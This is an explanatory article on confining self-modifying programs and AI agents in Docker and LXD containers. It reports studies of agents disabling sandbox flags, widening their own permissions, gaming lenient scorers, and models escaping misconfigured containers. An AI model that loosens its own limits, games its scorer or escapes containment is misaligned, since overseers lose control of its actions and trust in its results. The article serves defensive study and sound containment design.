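# Running self-modifying programs in Docker and LXD containers: what the isolation stops and what it does not

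## What are self-modifying programs and containers?

A self-modifying program changes its own code, or writes the code of its successor, and then runs the result. A container is a group of processes that share the host computer's operating system but can access only part of the machine and use only a limited amount of its memory and processor time. People who build self-modifying programs often run them in containers because nobody knows for certain what the new code will do before it starts. Docker and LXD are two tools for making containers on Linux.

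### Kinds of self-modifying program

The term "self-modifying program" covers programs that have little in common technically. In its oldest sense, it means machine code that alters itself while it runs. A processor fetches instructions from the same memory that holds data, so a program can overwrite its own instructions and then execute the new ones. Programmers of the first stored-program computers used this technique routinely because those machines had no better way to step through a list of numbers. The program added one to the address inside its own "load" instruction and repeated the loop. Just-in-time compilers in web browsers do something similar when they translate JavaScript into machine code, write that code into memory and jump to it. Self-altering machine code poses no special problem for a container, because the container restricts what a process may request from the operating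 system, regardless of which instructions led to the request or when they were written.

Evolutionary systems work on a longer timescale. They generate many candidate programs, run each one, and build the next batch from those that did best. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the candidates. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) attributes the systems' success to automatic testing, because running the candidates filters out the model's errors. The program that runs such a search usually stays the same, so the self-modification happens across generations of candidates rather than within any one program. This distinction is less clear in older systems such as EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It stored its own problem-solving rules as Lisp code that it could rewrite and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and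 colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO relied heavily on its user to judge the output and prune bad rules by hand.

Most of the current interest is in AI agents that edit their own scaffold, the ordinary code around a language model that gives it tools, prompts and a workflow. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which they break down into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent that edits its scaffold moves from $\Sigma_t$ to $\Sigma_{t+1}$ while $\theta$ stays exactly as it was. Retraining the model is the other route to self-improvement. It is slower and expensive, and harder to undo. Scaffold edits are changes to ordinary files, which an agent with a command line and a text editor can make for itself, and which a container can hold. The language model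 usually runs on its provider's servers, outside the container altogether.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) considers an agent to have changed itself only if later runs use the new version of its code; revising candidate code is not enough. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) separates agents that improve within a single run, on their current task, from agents that improve over generations and create new agents for future tasks. Deleting the container after every task erases changes made within a run, but changes passed between generations survive because the system is designed to carry them from one container into the next.

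### The loop

Evolutionary systems and scaffold-editing agents run on much the same loop. The controller, an ordinary program that starts, times and stops everything else, picks an existing version as the parent and copies its code. Something then changes the copy: random mutation in older evolutionary systems, a language model in newer ones, the parent itself in many agents that edit their own scaffold. The changed copy is a new generation. The controller runs it on a set of tasks, and the scorer, a program that tests the generation, gives it a score. The controller keeps the generation as a possible future parent or throws it away, and picks again. (Machine code that alters itself has only the middle of this, the change and the run.)

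*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) sets out a version of the loop based on HyperAgents, a system in which one part of the agent solves tasks and another, the meta agent, can modify both parts. The meta agent reads the record of earlier generations and writes a list of line-by-line changes, and the system applies the list to a copy of the parent. The score of a generation $h$ is its average over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

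$$y(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s_\tau(h),$$

where $s_\tau(h)$ is its score on task $\tau$. Earlier generations remain available as parents, so the record grows into a tree.

A controller that always took the top scorer as parent could get stuck on a version that no single change improves. Most systems therefore spread their choices. The Infinity Machine, Ganesan's AI agent for research problems, uses a rule from earlier systems to choose which previous solution to build on. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to

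$$\frac{\sigma\big(10\,(s-\bar{s})\big)}{1+c},$$

where $s$ is the candidate's score between 0 and 1, $\bar{s}$ is the average of the best three scores, $c$ is the number of children the candidate already has, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A childless candidate level with the top three gets a weight of 0.5. After one child its weight drops to 0.25, and by then a childless candidate that scored 0.1 lower, with a weight of about 0.27, is slightly the likelier pick.

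Systems differ more in which versions they keep. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept every generation that compiled and could still edit code, even if it scored poorly, because a poor generation can have a good descendant. The Infinity Machine is stricter about edits to the agent itself. It rejects an edit that lowers the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or that raises the cost to more than one and a half times the current version's. It also holds back any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 until a human has reviewed it, which is sensible because such a large jump is at least as likely to come from a broken test as from a brilliant edit.

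Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a more cautious theoretical design from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected future reward. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change instead, which means running the new code before they know whether it is an improvement.

If a generation could rewrite the controller or the scorer, the loop would still run, but the scores would be meaningless. The Infinity Machine therefore keeps its scorers, archive and budget in a fixed part that the agents cannot write to. Ganesan calls this part the "kernel", but it is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Write protection does not fix a scorer that rewards the wrong thing, and the agents still gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration.

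### Process, kernel, system call, root and host

A process is a running program. An ordinary computer has hundreds of them, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps them apart. This separation dates from the late 1950s, when computers began to switch between several programs and any one of them could disrupt the rest. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, cites Edgar Codd on the need to stop one process from making "accidental or fraudulent" changes to another. Designers responded by giving a small kernel unrestricted access to the hardware and making all other software go through it.

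A process goes through the kernel by making a system call. Suppose a new generation, written in Python, saves a file. Python's file functions make system calls, which switch the processor from running the program to running the kernel's code. The kernel checks whether the process's account may write in that location, then carries out the request or returns an error. Opening a network connection and starting another process work the same way. Without system calls, a process can do arithmetic in its own memory indefinitely, but apart from using up processor time, it can do very little to anything else.

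Root is the administrator account on a Linux system. The kernel skips most permission checks for root, so a process with root's full powers can read any file, stop any other process and load new code into the kernel. The host is the machine and operating system on which containers run, and root on the host has control of it. Root inside a container can have much less power, depending on the container's settings. LXD, for example, normally maps it to an account with no special privileges on the host.

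### Containers and virtual machines

Docker's *What is a container?* describes a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own filesystem, its own view of the system, and limits on memory and processor use. The container runs on the host's kernel, not in a separate machine. The kernel handles system calls from the container differently, mostly through two features: namespaces, which limit what a process can see, and control groups, which limit the resources it can use. For example, when a process in a container requests a list of running processes, the kernel returns only those in the same container.

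A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and boots a complete operating system with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor manages the virtual machines on a host. According to Docker, a container starts in about a second because it has no operating system to boot, but a virtual machine isolates more strongly because its boundary comes from the hardware and the hypervisor rather than from a shared kernel. If malicious code in a container finds a serious kernel flaw, the flaw is in the host's kernel, whereas in a virtual machine it is in the virtual machine's own kernel, and the code still has to get past the hypervisor.

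Randal thinks people make too much of this contrast. On Randal's reading of the history, it is a common misperception that virtual machines give better security and containers better performance. The two form a spectrum, techniques from one work in the other, and both expose more of the underlying machine than they need to. This is a fair reason not to assume that a virtual machine is safe, but a second kernel still makes a difference. The two are also often used together. Cloud servers are usually virtual machines that run many containers, and on macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a small Linux virtual machine. The same container can therefore run in quite different environments on a researcher's laptop and on a Linux server.

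Docker usually runs each part of an application, such as a web server or a database, in its own container. LXD makes system containers, which run a full Linux system just as it would run on a physical or virtual machine (Graber, 2016, *LXD 2.0*). From the inside, a system container looks very much like a virtual machine, but it doesn't have a virtual machine's isolation. It uses the host's kernel, which all system containers on that host share, according to *Containers and VMs* in Canonical's LXD manual. LXD can also create virtual machines, so knowing that a program runs in LXD is not enough to tell which kind of isolation it has.

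### Where LXC, Docker, LXD and Incus came from

The Linux kernel gained the parts of a container gradually, and its namespaces arrived between 2002 and 2013. Daniel Lezcano created the LXC project in August 2008 (Graber, 2024, *Introducing Incus*), and LXC combined namespaces and control groups into one tool for building system containers. Docker appeared in March 2013, built on LXC, and replaced it with its own library the next year. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that three in four software developers now use Docker's containers. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, announced LXD in November 2014 and released it in 2016. LXD is a daemon, or background service, that manages LXC containers and is meant to make them feel like virtual machines. It belonged to the Linux Containers community project until July 2023, when Canonical took it out. Aleksa Sarai, who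 had long packaged LXD for another version of Linux, made an independent copy of the code called Incus. When Sarai, Brauner and colleagues (2023) announced in *Introducing Incus* that Linux Containers would adopt the copy, its maintainers included almost the whole team that had created LXD.

### The threat model

A self-modifying program is untrusted code that the operator has chosen to run inside the container, whereas computer security often starts with an attacker trying to get in from outside. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) starts with untrusted code already inside and measures whether language models can break out of containers. The agent has a command line, a network connection and, in most tasks, root rights inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out. The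 study excludes attacks through the physical side effects of hardware, flaws in the hypervisor, and attempts to persuade a human operator to help.

An assessment of a self-modifying program should consider everything the code can reach, including what it can reach without escaping. The code can always reach the host's kernel, since its system calls go there. The operator decides what else it can reach, which may include directories shared with the host, an internet connection, passwords and access keys, the daemon that creates containers, or the files in which the controller and scorer keep their results. An escape means gaining access from inside the sandbox to something outside that the sandbox should have protected. A program that deletes the contents of a shared directory has not escaped, because the operator gave it access to that directory.

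A bug may make a generation launch copies of itself endlessly or clear the wrong folder, damaging whatever is within reach. Simple limits deal with most such cases. Selection for a high score is harder to contain because it repeats. If one generation happens to find a way to score well without doing the task, the controller keeps it and builds later generations from it, so the trick spreads even though nobody intended it. The gaming of scorers in the Infinity Machine falls somewhere between selection and design, since the agents were told to raise a score and were capable enough to look for gaps.

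The remaining case is a capable model that deliberately searches for a way out of the container. It can read code, test what the container allows and combine several small weaknesses into one escape route. A model might do this because someone has put hostile instructions in its input, or because escaping would serve a goal it already has. Marchand and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, saturates their public set of 18 escape tasks. The researchers deliberately put a known type of weakness in every task, so the result applies to badly configured or unpatched containers and doesn't show how the model would perform against a carefully set up one.

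## Why isolate a program that rewrites itself?

Before starting a self-modifying program, an operator can read the first version, the controller and the scorer, but most of the code that will eventually run does not exist yet. Later generations depend on a long series of model outputs and test scores, so two runs from the same starting point can end with quite different programs.

In a small experiment, somebody could read every generation of the program before it runs, but this soon becomes impractical. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues had a short program use GPT-4 to rewrite itself, and each round of rewriting took about 3,000 calls to the model. Software would have to check most of the code, and there are mathematical limits on what an automatic check can do.

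### What an automatic check can decide

The main limit is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to how its text reads.

The proof is short and adapts easily to practical questions, such as whether a program will ever delete a file. Suppose a checker could always determine this. For any program A, we can write a program B that simulates A without letting it touch real files, then deletes a file if the simulation finishes. B deletes a file exactly when A finishes, so running the checker on B would show whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

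The theorem still allows particular checks. A checker can search the text for a forbidden command, or run the program on a fixed test for one minute. It can also refuse any program that it can't show to be harmless, though it will then refuse some harmless ones too. Or it can require a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make machine-checked proofs about software much cheaper, because a model can write the proof along with the code and a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof. The operator then doesn't have to trust the model. But the proof covers only the property that somebody specified, and it is much easier to specify "never writes outside this directory" than "is a better agent".

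Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) worked out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* what this means for a loop that accepts or rejects new versions automatically. They call the test a gate, $V(p,q)$, which returns 1 if it accepts $q$ as a replacement for $p$ and 0 if it rejects $q$. Suppose $p$ outputs 0 and an output of 1 counts as better. Now let $q$ run the gate on itself and make the verdict wrong by outputting $1-V(p,q)$, which is 0 if the gate accepts $q$ and 1 if it rejects $q$.

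The gate is wrong about $q$ either way, because $q$ is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. No gate that always finishes can avoid both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for all programs. Letting the gate choose randomly does not remove this limit, and hiding its code only makes a program like $q$ harder to find.

This is a worst case, and ordinary generations don't look like $q$. Real loops also set time limits. If only the first $T$ steps of a program count and the list of candidates is finite, the gate can run them all and compare the results. The trick then fails because $q$ would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps.

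The guarantee then covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the program loses the ability to solve some tasks. Moser and colleagues construct an example that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the first version solves all of them, but too slowly for any to count, so it scores 0. Each update lets the program solve one task within the time limit but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, all of which pass the gate, the score is 5 and the program can solve only five of the ten tasks. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

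Isolation does not require this kind of prediction. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel only has to check whether that process may open that file at that moment, which is easy and has a definite result. It can therefore apply the same restrictions to code that nobody has read.

### Limits inside the code

Limits written into the program itself last only if each rewrite keeps them. An operator could require the first version to call the model at most five times, or to test new code in a sandbox, but the next version might drop either limit.

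STOP starts with an "improver", a program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own source code to improve:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L),$$

where $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model and $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by how well it improves other programs. With GPT-4, average performance on a test problem rose over the first rounds, though the model itself never changed. The rewrites also affected the limits. Later versions often left out the limits written into the first one, for "simplification". At least one tried to set up its own access to the language model with a larger allowance.

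To measure how often this sort of thing happened, the researchers added a sandbox flag to the improver's code, a setting that determined whether new code would run in a restricted environment. They had two models each produce 10,000 independent rewrites of the improver and counted those that appeared to turn off or bypass the flag. They then repeated the test with a comment beside the flag warning against changing it. The table gives the rates with 95% confidence intervals.

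| Comment beside the flag | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) |
| Warning not to change it | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) |

The warning did not lower the rate for either model, and the small increases could be due to chance. Where a rewrite included a reason for dropping the sandbox, the reason was efficiency or something similar. One rewrite ranked all its candidates outside the sandbox and then tested the best few inside it, after any damage would already have happened.

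This measurement was crude because the researchers never ran the rewrites. They only searched the text for two strings, one that switches the flag off and one that calls a Python function for executing text as code. The search could count a line that would never have executed or miss a bypass written differently, so the true rate may be higher or lower than 0.42%. No program broke out of a working sandbox. The experiment shows that a model asked to improve a program sometimes disables a safety setting in it without being told to.

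### Many rewrites

A rate of 0.42% is about one rewrite in 240, which sounds tolerable until the loop has run for a while. If each rewrite drops the limit with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ rewrites does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.0042$, this comes to about 29% for 80 rewrites and 98.5% for 1,000. The uncertainty in the measured rate matters more for short runs. Across the rate's confidence interval, the result ranges from 22% to 37% for 80 rewrites and from 95.5% to 99.7% for 1,000. Even GPT-3.5's lower rate of 0.12% gives 70% for 1,000 rewrites.

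The formula assumes that the rewrites are independent and equally risky. The 10,000 rewrites in the experiment were independent because each started from the same improver, but in a real loop each generation inherits its parent's code. Some lines of descent may be much more prone to dropping limits than others. If so, the bad rewrites cluster in fewer runs, and the chance that a given run contains at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate. The rate also comes from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and there is no good reason to expect today's models to have the same rate.

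### A newer measurement

No one seems to have repeated the STOP test on a current model, but Hossain and Mahmud (2026) did something close to it in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*. They studied an agent with a tool for changing its own settings. Some settings determine what the agent can do, such as which tools it has, and others limit it, such as where it may write files and who may send it messages. They took up the question after a real incident. A user asked the agent to create a file in the home directory, where it had no permission to write, so the agent added that directory to its own list of permitted locations and created the file.

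With nothing to stop it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna loosened a protected limit on 25 of 72 requests, or 35% (95% interval 25–46%). This figure and STOP's 0.42% can't be compared to show a trend. In half of the 72 cases, the user had asked for the protected change by name. In the other 36, the user described only a goal, and loosening a limit was the shortest way to reach it. The model did so in 8 of them. For instance, when a user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, the model opened the agent to the local network in five of six attempts. Hossain and Mahmud regard all this as compliance with users' requests.

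They also tested written prohibitions, more thoroughly than STOP's one-line warning. A prohibition that named the protected settings stopped every request that used those names, but it made no difference to requests that described a goal (10 of 36 loosened a limit, compared with 8 of 36 with no prohibition). A prohibition that described the forbidden effects had the opposite result. Using both together cut the number of loosened limits to 4 of 36, compared with 12 of 36 without them in the same run. That is still far too many for a safety limit.

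Hossain and Mahmud then moved the prohibition into the tool's code, so that the tool refused to save a protected setting whatever the model requested. The two main models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, but no case ended with one. As Hossain and Mahmud point out, the check has a large gap because it covers only that tool. An agent that also has a command line can edit the settings file directly.

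### Selection against limits

A program that rewrites itself may drop a limit by accident, but in a loop that keeps the best-scoring versions, whether that change survives depends on whether the limit was lowering the score. A limit on model calls usually does, because more calls allow more attempts at the task. Before Zelikman and colleagues strictly enforced their budgets, most of the programs that STOP produced stayed within them at first. The programs that went over budget scored better, and the improver selected them.

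*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied this effect in 411 runs of self-improvement loops. Each loop started with an agent whose instructions contained four written safeguards, and kept a new version if it did well enough on a batch of tasks. In one of the two test environments, the agent cleared out old entries in a simulated computer service, where careless deletion could remove an entry still in use. The safeguards included asking the owner before deleting. Following the safeguards used up steps, and when the agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30% of the ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none.

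Under those conditions, a loop that accepted any higher score lost its protection in 11 of 12 runs. A stricter loop accepted a new version only if its improvement was statistically significant. It still lost protection in 7 of 12 runs, because the significance test is meant to reject improvements that could be due to chance, and these improvements were real.

Larger tests made this worse. For a safeguard that costs the agent some of its success, So and colleagues approximate the chance that the strict rule accepts its removal as

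$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $g$ is the average gain from removing the safeguard, $n$ is the number of tasks in the batch, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a gain of 0.15 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 as an illustration. The chance of acceptance is about 38% with 20 tasks, 60% with 40 and 95% with 120. A bigger test is better at detecting that the safeguard costs something, and so better at getting rid of it. In the experiments, at a cost of 0.15, all six runs with 20-task batches kept their protection and all six with 40-task batches lost it.

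Safeguards that barely lower a program's score can also disappear by chance. If two safeguards prevent the same harm, removing one has no effect that a test would detect, so its survival depends on noise in the scores. The loss may become apparent only later. When So and colleagues took final versions that were still safe with the original model and ran them with a weaker one, versions from the loops with looser rules misused another person's login details in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for versions from the statistically strict loops.

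In 393 of the 411 runs, the researchers proposed the deletions themselves, one per generation, so the experiment measures what happens to a deletion under selection, not how often a model would suggest one. The safeguards were also sentences in a prompt, not code. The remedy that worked best was to reset the safety text to its original wording after every edit. All four loops tried this way kept the text and still improved at their tasks. But the researchers had to know which text mattered, and the reset didn't stop one loop from adding a new tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

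*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports of declining safety in agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow. Nearly all of these reports come from work on text and code. According to the survey, it is still an open question whether a loop with no human input can preserve a safety property over many rounds.

### Tierra

In 1989, Tom Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to model biological evolution by letting small machine-code programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The Internet worm, a self-copying program, had spread across the network in November 1988. Researchers at Los Alamos pointed out to Ray that evolving programs might be much harder to remove if they got out, and suggested running them on a simulated computer.

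Ray's *The Virtual Computer* describes Tierra's processor, which exists only in software and has a few registers, a small stack and its own machine language. The simulator is an ordinary program that reads an organism's next instruction as a number, looks up its meaning, changes the simulated registers or memory accordingly, and moves on. The real processor never executes an organism's code, so on the real computer the organisms are only data, like the text in a word processor. Ray also chose this design because almost any mutation breaks a program written in real machine code, and a simulated machine could have a more forgiving language.

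The first organism was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. Ray reports that tens of thousands of different self-copying programs evolved from it, some of which exploited other organisms' code or resources. None of these programs could alter the simulator. In 1995, Ray planned a version that would run across many computers and applied the same principle to the network. He writes in *Containment* that all messages would pass through simulation software "which does not evolve", with hard limits on how much each organism could send. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the plan.

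The simulator is software and can have bugs, so Ray (1996) overstated its safety in writing that the virtual system provided "absolute security". A mistake in how the simulator handles memory addresses, for example, could let an organism change something outside its simulated world. Random mutations of an 80-instruction program are unlikely to produce code that exploits such a mistake, but a language model that can read the simulator's source code would have a much better chance of writing it.

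Tierra's method is also hard to apply to modern agents. Its organisms need only processor time and memory, whereas a coding agent needs a Python interpreter, a filesystem, third-party software and often a network connection. A container supplies these by letting the agent's code run on the real processor and call the real kernel, so the code can reach much more than a Tierran organism could.

### Where enforcement has to sit

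Ray's organisms could not write to the simulator, and the settings check in Hossain and Mahmud's experiment held only while the agent had no other way to write to the settings file. In general, a program must not be able to write to whatever enforces its limits. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) bases its own containment on this rule: "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach." The agent in that study sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers did not count any protection inside its virtual machine as a security boundary. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that, under selection, a check the agent can loosen or delete becomes one more thing to optimize.

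The rule still allows a great deal of self-modification. In *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits its own scaffold while working. It can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and even its method of improving itself. Only a few things are out of its reach, including the stored credentials, the record of past actions, and a separate "guardian" program that controls whether a new version can start. These limits protect the record and the replacement procedure, but by default the guardian checks only that the new version builds. A version that builds may still behave badly, so the agent's actions also take place in a sandbox.

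In practice, the rule often means moving a limit from one program to another. A generation may contain a line that stops it after ten minutes, but its successor may not. If the controller runs the timer and kills the process, no edit to the generation can remove the limit. A service outside the sandbox can also count calls to the language model, and the controller can start each generation inside a container instead of relying on the generation to use one. The operator also has to look for indirect routes. If the controller reads the ten-minute limit from a file in a directory it shares with the program, the program can still change the limit, even though the timer runs outside the sandbox.

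## How does Docker confine the code in a container?

The kernel enforces most of Docker's limits on a generation, and the generation cannot edit them there. When the controller asks for a new container, the Docker daemon sets up the limits before starting the generation's first process. Every process the generation starts later inherits them. The daemon normally runs as root, so Docker advises that only trusted users should control it, and a generation should have no way to send it requests.

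### Namespaces

A namespace limits what a generation can see by giving a group of processes its own version of a resource that every process on the machine would otherwise share.

A generation cannot stop a process outside its container, for example, because it has no way to refer to one. The kernel gives every process a number, and a program has to use that number to stop another process. A generation might be process 48,213 on the host and process 1 in its container. Inside the container, numbers refer only to the container's own processes.

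The network namespace gives the container its own network interface and address. According to Docker's *Running containers*, networking is on by default, and the container can make outgoing connections. Docker compares the containers on a host to physical machines plugged into the same Ethernet switch, so two generations running at the same time may be able to exchange data. An operator can start a container without a network. The container then has only a loopback interface, which its own processes can use to communicate with one another.

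All containers share some parts of the kernel, such as the host's clock and the kernel's store of keys, so other mechanisms have to keep programs away from them. Account numbers are also the same inside and outside a container by default. A program in a Docker container runs as root unless the operator or the image specifies another account, and this root has the same account number, 0, as root on the host. Docker can map it to an account without root's privileges on the host, but the operator has to turn that on.

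### Control groups

Namespaces do not limit how much a program can use, so a program that can see only its own processes can still try to start a million of them. The kernel uses control groups to add up what a group of processes uses and to step in when they reach a limit. But according to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container has no limit by default and can use as much memory and processor time as the host's kernel will give it. The number of processes is also unlimited unless the operator or the daemon's configuration sets a maximum.

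A processor limit slows a program down. The kernel divides time into periods of 100 milliseconds and gives the group a quota for each period. With a limit of two CPUs, the quota is 200 milliseconds of processor time. A program with eight busy threads on an eight-core machine uses up the quota in 25 milliseconds, and the kernel then pauses it for the remaining 75. The program gets no error message and can keep running this way for weeks.

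Once a container reaches its process limit, the kernel refuses to start another process and returns an error. Threads count toward the limit too, so a limit that looks generous can break an ordinary program that runs many tests in parallel.

If a container reaches its memory limit and the kernel cannot free enough of the container's memory, the kernel kills one of the container's processes. Without a limit, the container can use up the host's memory, and the kernel may then kill any process on the host. Docker makes its own daemon less likely to be killed, but it does not protect the controller, which is an ordinary process on the host.

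Control groups also limit resources without hiding them from the container. Standard tools inside a container report the host's swap space, the disk space that the kernel uses as overflow for memory, even if the container isn't allowed to use any of it. A generation that checks the available swap space before starting a large job can therefore overestimate how much it can use.

### Capabilities

Linux divides root's powers into 41 capabilities, which programs can hold separately. Root in a Docker container keeps 14 of them by default and loses the other 27. These are the 14 that Docker keeps:

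| Area | Capabilities kept | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Files | DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, CHOWN, FSETID, SETFCAP, MKNOD | Ignoring file permissions, changing owners and special permissions, creating device files |
| Accounts | SETUID, SETGID, SETPCAP | Switching to another user or group, changing a process's capabilities |
| Processes | KILL | Sending signals to other users' processes |
| Network | NET_BIND_SERVICE, NET_RAW | Using ports below 1024, building network packets by hand |
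| Other | SYS_CHROOT, AUDIT_WRITE | Changing a process's root directory, writing to the kernel's audit log |

Most of the capabilities Docker grants let root run the container like a small server, installing software and managing accounts. The 27 it withholds include those for loading code into the kernel, restarting the machine and setting the clock, as well as SYS_ADMIN, a broad capability that covers mounting file systems and much else.

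MKNOD lets root create a file that stands for one of the host's hard disks, but opening the file fails because the container's control group allows only a few harmless devices, such as the random number generator. DAC_OVERRIDE matters more for a self-modifying program because it lets root bypass file permissions. If the operator puts the scorer in the same container and marks its file as read-only, a generation running as root can still rewrite it.

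According to Red Hat's *secure your containers one weird trick*, processes in a container cannot gain a capability that the container started without, even by running a program that normally gives its user root's powers. Docker recommends removing every capability that the program does not need. A Python program that only works on its own files usually needs none of Docker's 14 default capabilities.

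### The seccomp filter

Most system calls need no capability, and every call runs code in the shared kernel that might have a flaw. Docker filters these calls with seccomp, a kernel feature that checks each call before the kernel acts on it. Docker's default filter lists the permitted calls, and any other call returns a permission error. Docker says it disables around 44 of more than 300 calls, although its table of significant blocked calls now has 55 entries, a few of which are blocked only for certain uses.

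Many of the calls the filter blocks would fail anyway, because a default container lacks the capabilities they need. Mounting a file system, for example, requires SYS_ADMIN. The filter adds more protection against calls that need no capability. It blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because programs could exploit flaws in it to break out of containers. It also blocks a type of socket that connects programs to the kernel's cryptography functions. A flaw there, CVE-2026-31431, could give a program extra powers inside its container, and the filter prevents programs from reaching it through these sockets whether or not the host's kernel has a fix.

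In both cases, the block came after someone discovered a flaw. The filter still permits about 250 calls, and any of them could have an unreported flaw. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective". Permitting far fewer calls would protect better but would break ordinary software.

The filter can check which system call a program makes and its numeric arguments, but it can't read the name of the file involved. It therefore can't let a generation of the program save its results while preventing it from overwriting its own source.

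### AppArmor and SELinux

AppArmor and SELinux can make such distinctions. Each uses rules about which files a program may use and how, and the kernel applies these rules even to root. Ubuntu normally comes with AppArmor, and Red Hat's versions of Linux with SELinux.

On a host with AppArmor, Docker generates a set of rules called docker-default and applies it to every container unless the operator chooses another. The rules are broad, and an early version, preserved in the source code of Google's Fuchsia operating system, gives blanket permission for network and file access. They forbid particular dangerous actions, such as mounting file systems or changing sensitive kernel settings. A generation can rewrite its own source under these rules, and the operator would have to write stricter ones to protect, say, the scorer's directory.

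SELinux labels processes and files and allows access only if its policy permits that combination. A container may therefore be unable to use a host folder until the folder has a suitable label. Docker can give the folder a shared label, which lets all containers use it, or a private label, which lets only one use it. A private label makes sense for generations of a program that should not read each other's results.

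The restrictions described above are those of an ordinary container. A privileged container gets every capability and access to all the host's devices, and runs without the seccomp filter or the default AppArmor and SELinux restrictions. Docker warns that code in such a container can take control of the host.

### Image layers and a program that overwrites its own source

A container's files come from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers. One layer might hold Ubuntu's files, the next Python, and the top one the generation's source code. For each container, Docker adds a thin writable layer on top, which stores any changes the container makes to its own file system.

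Containers from the same image share its read-only layers. Docker's *Storage drivers* describes five containers running from one 7.75 MB image, which take up no extra space for files because none has changed anything yet. A controller can therefore start hundreds of generations from the same base with little extra disk space, and no generation can alter the base for the others.

Suppose the source code is in agent.py, a file in the image, and the generation, running as root, overwrites it. The seccomp filter permits the system calls, root can bypass the file permissions, and the default AppArmor rules allow the change. With overlay2, long Docker's usual storage system, Docker searches the layers from the newest down until it finds agent.py, copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. Programs in the container then find only the copy, and the original in the image is unchanged.

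The running generation keeps using the old source, which Python loaded into memory when the program started. The new code takes effect only when the program starts again. If the generation exits, its container stops, but Docker keeps the writable layer by default, so restarting that container runs the new code. Removing the container deletes the layer, including the change, and a new container from the same image has the old agent.py.

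If agent.py is in a folder mounted from the host, the change goes straight to the file on the host. Such folders are writable by default, and removing the container does not undo its changes to them. The next container that mounts the folder will run the new code. Because root inside the container has the same user ID as root on the host, the generation can also change files in the folder that belong to the host's root user.

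The controller can carry a change into the next generation by copying the new source out of the stopped container before removing it, or by giving each generation a mounted folder for its output. Copying lets the controller select which files to keep. A mounted folder is simpler, but the generation can write anything to it at any time, even after producing the code intended for the next generation.

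### A worked generation

Suppose a controller gives a generation 2 CPUs, 4 GB of memory, at most 256 processes and 10 minutes to run. The generation has no network and no capabilities, runs under an ordinary account instead of root, and cannot write to its root file system, which holds the files from the image. It needs somewhere to write, so the operator adds a scratch directory of 1 GB, held in memory, and an output folder on the host for the next generation's code. (An agent that calls a language model while it runs would also need a connection to the model.)

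Dropping capabilities is useful even for an ordinary account, which normally has none, because programs such as sudo raise the privileges of whoever runs them. Dropping the capabilities beforehand limits what such a program can grant. Docker also has a "no new privileges" option, which stops sudo and similar programs from working.

The table shows how these settings cope with five faults that a bad rewrite might introduce.

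| Fault | What stops it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | The controller's 10-minute timeout | The CPU limit, which only slows the loop |
| Runaway process creation | The limit of 256 processes, then the timeout for those already running | The CPU limit |
| Memory exhaustion | The 4 GB memory limit, with swap turned off | The timeout, which may come too late |
| Full disk | The read-only root file system, the scratch directory's size limit, and separate limits on the output folder and logs | The memory limit, except for files held in memory |
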